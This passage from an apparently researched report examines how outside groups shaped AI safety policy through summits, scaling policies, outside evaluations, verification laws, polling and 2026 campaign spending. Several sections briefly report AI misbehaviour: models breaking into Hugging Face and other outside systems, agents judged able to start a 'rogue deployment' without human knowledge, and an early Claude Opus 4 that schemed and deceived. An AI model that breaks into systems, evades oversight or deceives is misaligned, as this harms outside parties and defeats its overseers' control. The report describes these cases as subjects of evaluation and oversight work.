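Outside experts tried to stop this and failed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and Stuart Russell called the leaked draft "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude," quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Amodei had no more success, and called the summit a "missed opportunity," Kroet reported. If building frontier models gave a company much influence over a summit's agenda, Anthropic should have been able to keep safety on this one, though other developers may have been happy with the result.

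In *The Paris AI Summit*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the summit's turn away from existential threats but still thought the meeting had wasted an opportunity. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

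### New Delhi and after

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the largest so far, with hundreds of thousands of visitors, and the government focused it on development and inclusion. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave keynote speeches and posed for photographs with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, access that no nonprofit had. Michael Kratsios, representing the White House, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI," according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026).

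The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes as free of concrete commitments. Frontier companies separately promised to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage data, so the first promise required little change from them. Earlier that month, in a foreword to the international report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had drawn attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but his government's list of company commitments included none.

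Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever," but that none of this reached the official outcome.

The safety agenda lasted about 15 months at the summits, from Bletchley to Paris. Each host chooses the subject, and outside groups could not make France or India continue what Britain had started. Their influence lasted longer where it had produced an institution with its own staff and budget. The British institute survived changes of government and name, and the science report has continued despite two summits that made little use of it.

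The report's 2026 edition is narrower than earlier ones, covering only risks at the frontier of AI. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating a broader scientific panel that the United Nations created in August 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended much the same division of labor a year earlier. Outside experts have also met outside the summits. Singapore's government hosted a conference on AI safety research two months after the Paris summit, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Kroet that the summit had given the false impression that people disagree about safety.

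The next summit will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust," according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The organizers have opened their preparatory meetings to researchers and civil society, which gives outside groups an earlier chance to influence the program than they had in Paris. People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) were tired of summits that end in principles nobody carries out. If outside groups get safety back onto the agenda in Geneva, they will then have to persuade the United Arab Emirates, which hosts the 2028 summit, to keep it there.

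## Who writes the safety standards and tests that developers follow?

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul began as a proposal from the nonprofit METR. In 2023 its staff, then working under the name ARC Evals, were promoting what they called a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer would state which dangerous abilities its current protections could handle and when it would have to stop building or releasing stronger models. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish something similar, but none of the three requires them to stop building or releasing models.

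### How a nonprofit's proposal became law

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which draws heavily on Paul Christiano's thinking, divides a responsible scaling policy into five parts. The table compares these parts with Anthropic's policy after its largest revision, in February 2026.

| Part | ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Thresholds remain, but the lower of two for automated AI research is gone |
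| Protections | Match safeguards to the model's abilities | Existing safeguards stay binding; security against theft by states is now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Evaluation | Catch warning signs promptly | A public risk report every three to six months |
| Response | Be ready to pause | No commitment to pause |
| Accountability | Let outsiders verify and criticize | Outside review of some risk reports, and a yearly outside check on procedures |

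ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be too weak by themselves. It hoped companies would try out procedures that regulators could later make stricter. In October 2023 it edited its page on these commitments to make this clearer, after readers worried that it seemed to recommend them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic adopted the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. The company added AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards, but left the fourth level and above largely undefined. It also committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

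Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, as did ARC Evals' earlier proposal. ARC Evals would have let a cautious company continue if reckless competitors made stopping more dangerous, but only after the company had pushed hard for regulation and then told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency." According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, the second policy allowed one whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

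In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment altogether. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred candor to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they also saw that a company stopping work gives governments a credible sign of danger, which an alarming report doesn't do if the company carries on. They feared that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

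Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks by then. Anthropic plausibly claims some of the credit, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, but the British government was also promoting the idea before the Bletchley summit, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges. METR publishes sample drafts and offers to help any lab considering a framework (METR's *Published company policies*). The companies' frameworks are rather different. Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

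State legislators adopted the format of company safety policies but left most of the content to the companies, so a developer that removes a voluntary promise from its policy generally has no legal duty to keep that promise. ARC Evals had said in 2023 that regulators shouldn't simply copy company policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves, but regulators mostly copied the policies.

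This history counts against the strong version of the seat-at-the-table claim, because the people who designed one of the most widely adopted ideas in AI policy did not build frontier models. It also gives the weak version some support, because legislators could defend the laws more easily by pointing to policies that large companies already followed, and Anthropic was the first to adopt one.

### What outside evaluators get to see

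Most evaluators get the same access to a model as an ordinary user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that only a few get early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence what the evaluators test and publish. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would benefit from more auditing, but METR's published terms support much of the paper's description.

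METR disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR got better terms a few months later for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

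The four companies could not veto that report, but they decided which of their private information METR could publish, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It rarely objected to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need for its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and few evaluators are as open about such compromises, but readers can't tell how much a less accommodating evaluator would have published.

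Access was narrower when something had gone wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and later invited them back twice. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using.

Apollo's best-known finding became public in May 2025, when the developer, Anthropic, disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version in which it said it had fixed the underlying fault. Apollo's warning may have sped up the fix, or Anthropic may have been making it anyway.

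### How METR changed OpenAI's tests

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone would be able to download and alter it, and OpenAI could not take it back after release. Its researchers had therefore retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. They asked METR and other outsiders to review their methods.

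METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, all within limits that OpenAI had set. For example, each had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten human experts. A higher score on that test might therefore have pushed a new model into OpenAI's "High" risk category.

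OpenAI then reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA. It also added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the dangerous retraining as practice material. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. The adopted recommendations included five of the six that METR considered most urgent.

On the sixth, METR wanted OpenAI to publish clear criteria for the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. METR could improve the test but could not find out what score would have counted as failing.

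*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (OpenAI, 2025) says that its results "contributed to our decision to openly release gpt-oss." METR, an outside group, therefore changed evidence that OpenAI used in an important decision, though as far as anyone can tell it didn't change the decision itself. OpenAI had not asked METR whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

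Other reviews have changed what companies write. METR examined one version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, then a revised version three weeks later. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. When Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude automating research, METR (2026) also replied publicly that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

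In the fall of 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses (METR). When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The timing suggests that the testers had some influence, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act after the Hugging Face break-in.

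### Do companies respond to scorecards?

Scorecards need much less cooperation from developers. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives the leading developers letter grades based largely on public information. The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments works similarly.

It is hard to show that a bad grade has changed a company's behavior. The institute first published its index in 2024, and in July 2026 its reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The grades did not prevent this, although the companies might have retreated further without them.

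Grades may matter more once insurers and government buyers rely on them. Brundage and colleagues expect both groups to ask for independent assessments, which would make a poor result expensive. Scorecards could also help identify safeguards that Anthropic lacks, since its 2026 policy promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly more effective and costs about the same. But METR, which has some of the best information for comparing companies, avoided inviting such comparisons in its 2026 pilot. The Future of Life Institute compares companies freely but has much less information about their internal practices.

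### Who can afford to sit on standards committees?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is fairly open to outside groups. It publishes voluntary guidance, accepts comments from anyone, and has set up a consortium on AI safety whose members include METR (METR). In 2024 METR commented on NIST's drafts about generative AI and the misuse of powerful models. Commenting takes little more than staff time, though that is still a real burden for a nonprofit with three technical employees.

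The US government's tests of new models are much less open. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the federal testing framework would keep its criteria and the names of its "trusted partners" secret. If outside groups are among those partners, the public can't judge their work.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Experts join through national standards bodies, some of which charge fees, and attend meetings for years. A large company can assign an employee to this work. The EU subsidizes a few organizations that represent consumers and workers, but an AI safety nonprofit generally has to cover its own costs. It may reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere, because these standards mostly concern uses such as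 hiring, while the Code of Practice covers frontier models.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members, so a nonprofit cannot join, whatever its budget. The forum publishes recommended practices for testing, and METR used one of its terms, "methodology review," to describe the gpt-oss work. Membership gives frontier developers an advantage, because they can agree on what counts as good practice before regulators choose a standard. Evaluators have since set up their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum.

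Testing is much more expensive than attending meetings. METR estimated that using AI models to analyze the Hugging Face break-in would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices, which OpenAI covered. Evaluators also have to protect the secrets that companies share. METR reported two attacks on its systems in 2026, including one that led to the theft of a key for accessing public models. METR can afford better security than most evaluators because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

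### Which questions require a frontier model?

An outside group can design a safety framework, compare companies' promises and test released models without permission. If a model's weights are public, the group can also retrain it and examine its internal workings. None of this requires building a frontier model, and some of it has influenced laws.

Questions about unreleased models can require evidence from the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's claims about automated research using an internal review, some results from the company's monitoring, details of a staff survey, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report. An outsider couldn't have reconstructed this evidence by testing a public chatbot. METR didn't need to train a model to assess the evidence, and it disagreed with Anthropic.

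Developers have been unable to answer some questions too. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily show that the risk is low, though the results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

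That weakens one of Anthropic's original reasons for building frontier models, which was that someone would need to gather compelling evidence if the models proved very dangerous. Anthropic now says that its thresholds mostly failed to create agreement about the risks, because its own uncertainty weakened its case to others. Mythos later gave officials more convincing evidence about hacking, so the original argument isn't wrong for every risk.

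The seat-at-the-table claim about knowledge therefore holds for access to private facts, but it is a much weaker argument for founding another developer. A new developer would learn about its own models, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to inspect OpenAI's models.

### Could a law replace the companies' cooperation?

The FRONTIER Act shows what a legal right to this information might look like. Under the July 2026 text published by Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to give their yearly auditors timely access to records, staff and systems. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

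Unlike the companies in METR's pilot, a developer could not leave this process silently. It could face the act's daily fines for refusing a verifier access. It could remove trade secrets and security details from the public report, but it would have to explain the removals, and officials could challenge them. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which auditors in Illinois will not do.

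Developers would still keep some power, because they would choose and pay their verifiers. Brundage and colleagues cite the warning of Enron, whose auditors depended on a few large clients. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body that audits the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the license of a verifier that does poor work, but it would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one incentive to be careful.

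There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, and suggests pairing an organization like RAND with a civil rights group. Brundage and colleagues think that audits able to rule out serious deception by a company aren't yet technically possible. A law could remove the need for a company's permission fairly quickly, but training enough auditors would take longer, and many of the qualified people have worked at the labs.

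### Draft rules that might exclude nonprofits

Outside groups did much to promote licensed verifiers. The nonprofit Fathom has held workshops on the idea, including one in Paris described in its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. California bill SB 813 would create a commission to register AI auditors and designate some as independent verification organizations, according to the California Assembly. A New York bill on outside verification followed in July 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026).

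Some existing evaluators might not qualify for a federal license. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a November blog post (ethanelasky, 2026), describes draft conditions that people involved in writing legislation had mentioned at an event. Verifiers might have to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring anyone who had left a frontier lab, and refuse money from funders with ties to the labs. The blogger thought such conditions might exclude METR or Apollo, and warned that a developer could then use a weaker, licensed verifier as a shield.

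The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one person's account of private conversations, which includes no names or draft text. The licensing provisions in the July version of the FRONTIER Act contain none of these conditions. The Act requires verifiers to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, but leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which could add similar conditions later.

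Two of the reported conditions have a reasonable purpose. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. Imposing one now would be difficult because so few people are qualified, as the Future of Life Institute conceded to the EU. A ban on money linked to the labs would also reduce conflicts of interest, but a strict version might cover any group funded by Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

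The for-profit condition is harder to defend. A company that depends on fees from the developers it inspects has more reason to please them than a nonprofit that depends on donations. METR isn't completely independent either, because developers give it free access to their models. If the FRONTIER Act passed, Commerce would have to decide whether free access disqualifies an evaluator, and a strict rule could exclude some of the people who know the most about the work.

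## Who has moved public opinion and elections?

Groups without access to AI labs or the White House can still appeal to voters. AI safety groups have done so since 2023 through open letters, a bestselling book and, in 2026, tens of millions of dollars in campaign spending. Americans became more worried about AI during these years, and candidates backed by the AI industry lost most of their close races in the 2026 midterms, but it is hard to show that the safety groups caused either outcome.

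### When did Americans start to worry?

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, runs one of the most useful series of polls on AI. It asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 11,004 |
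| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 11,201 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 5,410 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 5,023 |

All of the increase came in the first eight months. ChatGPT had been public for less than two weeks when Pew began the December 2022 survey. By the next survey, OpenAI had released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter, the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction, and AI was in the news almost daily. These events came too close together to measure their effects separately.

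AI products probably mattered more than the open letters. The Future of Life Institute published a letter about AI in 2015, with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signatories, but the political reaction was not comparable to the one that followed the 2023 letter. The comparison is imperfect because the 2015 letter was milder, but the 2023 letter also reached people who had just seen a chatbot write an essay.

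Concern then stayed flat for two years while the safety groups grew. Their campaigns may have kept concern from falling as the novelty wore off, or may have had little effect on the general public.

### How many people fear extinction?

People who say they are concerned about AI may be thinking of scams or their jobs. In April 2023, after the pause letter but before the Center for AI Safety's statement, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults directly about extinction, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Smaller YouGov surveys in 2025 found 37% in March and 43% a few months later. The statement therefore doesn't seem to have produced a lasting rise in concern about extinction.

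Support for a policy in polls depends heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023 YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development because of profound risks to humanity, and 69% supported the pause. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, described it more neutrally to 2,444 US adults that month and estimated that 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. The two samples also differed, but some of YouGov's respondents were probably deferring to the technology leaders.

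Support for regulation is broader and less sensitive to wording. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That fall the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults, and 64% said that people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never develop it. The institute was campaigning for that position, but its result is no more favorable to regulation than Gallup's.

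This support also predates the campaigns. In 2018, when few Americans had used a capable chatbot, researchers at what became GovAI surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management. Safety groups can't take credit for a majority that already existed, but they could try to make politicians notice it.

### What did the letters and the book achieve?

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and no major lab paused, though the idea did reach the Senate hearings.

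The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction was a single sentence that proposed no policy, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could sign it without changing their companies' plans. Their signatures made it hard for officials to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry. The nonprofit wrote the sentence, but the developers gave it much of its credibility, which supports the weak version of the seat-at-the-table claim.

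In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Hinton. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, as the institute gained support from the populist right and celebrities, who had not been prominent in the 2023 campaigns. The three lab leaders, whose earlier agreement had been the most surprising, did not sign.

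A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will lose control of it, and that it will kill everyone. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Only a small share of adults read even a bestseller, so any effect on national opinion would have to come through press coverage or the people in politics who read it.

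ControlAI lobbied British legislators individually rather than appealing to the general public. Its staff briefed members of both houses of Parliament and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had agreed by December 2025. This result is easier to check than a shift in the polls because each supporter is named and took a public position after ControlAI asked. The campaign influenced the agenda, but it had no legislative text to influence because the government still hadn't introduced the AI bill it had promised in 2024.

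### Do warnings about extinction change minds?

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or emphasized its benefits.

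The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risk without making them less concerned about current harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against a common complaint from critics of the AI safety groups. Still, participants worried more about current harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

So the message can raise concern, at least for the few minutes between reading a headline and answering a question. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether the concern lasted or changed anybody's vote. They also didn't compare messengers, so their results can't show whether a warning from Anthropic persuades more people than the same warning from a nonprofit. The seat-at-the-table claim assumes that it does, but the gap between the two 2023 pause polls is only weak evidence that the messenger's status matters.

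### How data centers changed the subject

By 2026 much of the public anger was about data centers, an issue the safety groups had not campaigned on. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that on the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40. Residents were responding to electricity bills, tax breaks and construction near their homes. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data center buildout and AI systems that "no one asked for."

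Democrats aired ads against tech companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democratic Party's campaign committee suggested AI and data centers as a theme to friendly groups in almost half of the key House races, focusing on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for developers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes a Montana ad in which Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. This was the safety groups' own argument, but it aired alongside a lot of material about power bills.

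The developers themselves caused some of the alarm. Curi (2026) reports in *Exclusive: AI safety money floods into political races* that candidates found AI money awkward to accept partly because of warnings of catastrophe from inside the industry and fights over data centers. Jacob Coxon gave one of those warnings when he resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had also broken into outside systems that summer, which probably frightened people more than any letter did.

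### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

US law calls a super PAC's spending for or against a federal candidate an independent expenditure and requires the super PAC to report it. Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI-related spending in the midterms.

Leading the Future, which attacked Alex Bores over New York's RAISE Act, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Curi reports that Brockman canceled a second $25 million gift, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

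Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation leads Public First, which was founded to oppose Leading the Future. Public First works through one super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Transformer reported in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026. Anthropic later raised its total to $40 million.

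Three other groups spent less. Guardrails Alliance, funded by tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign veterans, tried to defeat candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, mainly for state races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, put their spending at $1.9 million by June 22, 2026.

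### Which totals count the same money twice?

Press reports used at least seven totals for this money. Many of them overlap, and few measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it can't simply be added |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Covers affiliated groups as well as super PACs |
| $75.8 million | Money raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs | Probably overlaps heavily with the $140 million |
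| Over $80 million | What Public First Action said it had raised by June 30, 2026 | Some of it went on to super PACs, which report it again |
| $40 million | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | At least half is already in the $80 million |
| $48 million | Political money from AI safety groups and individual donors by October | Mixes donations, fundraising and spending |
| $11.7 million | Money raised by Guardrails Alliance | Already in the $48 million |
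| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI super PACs on both sides by November 6 | Donors' gifts paid for this spending |

The first two figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Citation Needed, writer Molly White's site, which follows tech money in politics. Public First Action announced its total in June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

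The $48 million figure is the least reliable. Curi calls it spending, but it includes AI researchers' personal donations and Guardrails Alliance, for which she gives only the amount raised. If a researcher gave $100,000 to a super PAC that spent it on ads, the total might include that money twice, and Curi doesn't explain how the analysts handled such cases. The figure is a plausible rough measure of the money on the safety side, but it shouldn't be added to Public First's totals.

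According to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, Public First's Democratic super PAC has raised $20.74 million, but $19.45 million of that came from other parts of the same network. One of those parts, a super PAC also called Public First, raised $4.91 million and passed on $4.05 million. Adding the two super PACs' totals would count that $4.05 million twice.

Anthropic's $40 million isn't formally election spending either. Sledge reports that the company barred Public First Action from using the money on elections. The nonprofit gave $15.4 million to the Democratic super PAC, but it had other donors, so it may well have kept to the condition. Still, a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

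Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes money from both sides of the debate over regulation, including Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future, so only part of it is for fighting regulation.

Independent expenditures are a better basis for comparison. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts them at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the groups that wanted more regulation. The exact amounts are uncertain, since White's tracker shows a total of $79 million rather than $72.3 million, and press reports put Leading the Future's spending on one Senate race well above the amount in the filings. The pro-regulation side still seems to have spent more, whereas the industry spent more on lobbying. Some of the pro-regulation side's advantage came from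 people who work at frontier labs.

### What happened to Alex Bores?

The two networks spent far more on Bores than on anyone else. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

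Estimates of the spending in support of Bores vary. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million, which fits Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks. City & State (2026) puts the total supporting Bores at about $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. By any of these estimates, Bores's supporters spent over 50% more than his opponents.

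He lost to Micah Lasher 39% to 35% with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had once worked for Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had his backing, so he might have won without any AI money in the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes him as telling both sides "to get lost" after his victory.

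Leading the Future probably gained little if it wanted a congressman who would leave AI companies alone. It may have gained more if it wanted to warn other legislators against writing AI safety bills. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that its attacks also made Bores nationally known. The attacks also prompted Public First to spend more money on one House primary than most candidates ever receive.

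Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Congress in San Francisco with Public First's support and won in November.

### Did money decide the general election?

Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same approach at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the model. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

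Leading the Future did worse when it took risks. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Gage also classes House races in Montana and North Carolina as competitive, and Leading the Future lost both.

Public First's results show why these defeats are weak evidence about the effect of the AI networks' spending. It supported candidates of both parties because they favored AI safeguards. Of the Public First candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which AI network paid for the ads.

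Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their lists add up to 11 because both included Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The only defeat that the national swing can't explain is that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

The ads often had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA," while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Any votes that ads like these changed were not changed by persuading voters about AI.

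### Did AI decide many votes?

Three polls from the fall of 2026 appear to disagree about this:

- Fewer than 0.5% of voters called AI or data centers the most important issue for their vote in a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let them name any issue.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.
- In NBC's exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

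All three results can be accurate because they measure different things. A voter who cares most about the cost of living may say yes when a pollster asks whether AI also mattered. The exit poll probably exaggerates AI's effect, since people readily agree that a topic in the news is important. The *Times* poll probably understates it, because voters who blame data centers for their electricity bills may have answered "the economy."

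Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the day after the election that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This fits the polls and how Public First's results split by party. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and tech. The disagreement is fairly small, because Hashim and his colleagues had also written that AI added to worries about corruption, jobs and bills, all of which helped Democrats.

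Both camps had reasons to slant the evidence. In the last week of the campaign, safety groups published new analysis and ads almost daily to show that AI was a major issue, while industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. Carson made the better argument for the safety side when he said that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters," even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. Such voters have shaped the politics of gun control and abortion for decades, but it isn't clear yet that AI has a comparable bloc.

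### How spending works without changing votes

A super PAC can influence a legislator who never faces one of its ads. Suppose a state senator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill. She has seen Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores, and she knows it still has money. Even if she doesn't believe the ads defeated him, a small chance of facing the same campaign may be enough to make her sponsor a bill on another subject instead.

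Unspent money is powerful because it can deter legislators. Leading the Future had more than $31 million left at the end of June, enough for three more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. It couldn't have attacked every legislator who supported AI regulation, but each of them could worry about being one of the three. The threat is much weaker if many legislators defy it together, because each is then less likely to be targeted.

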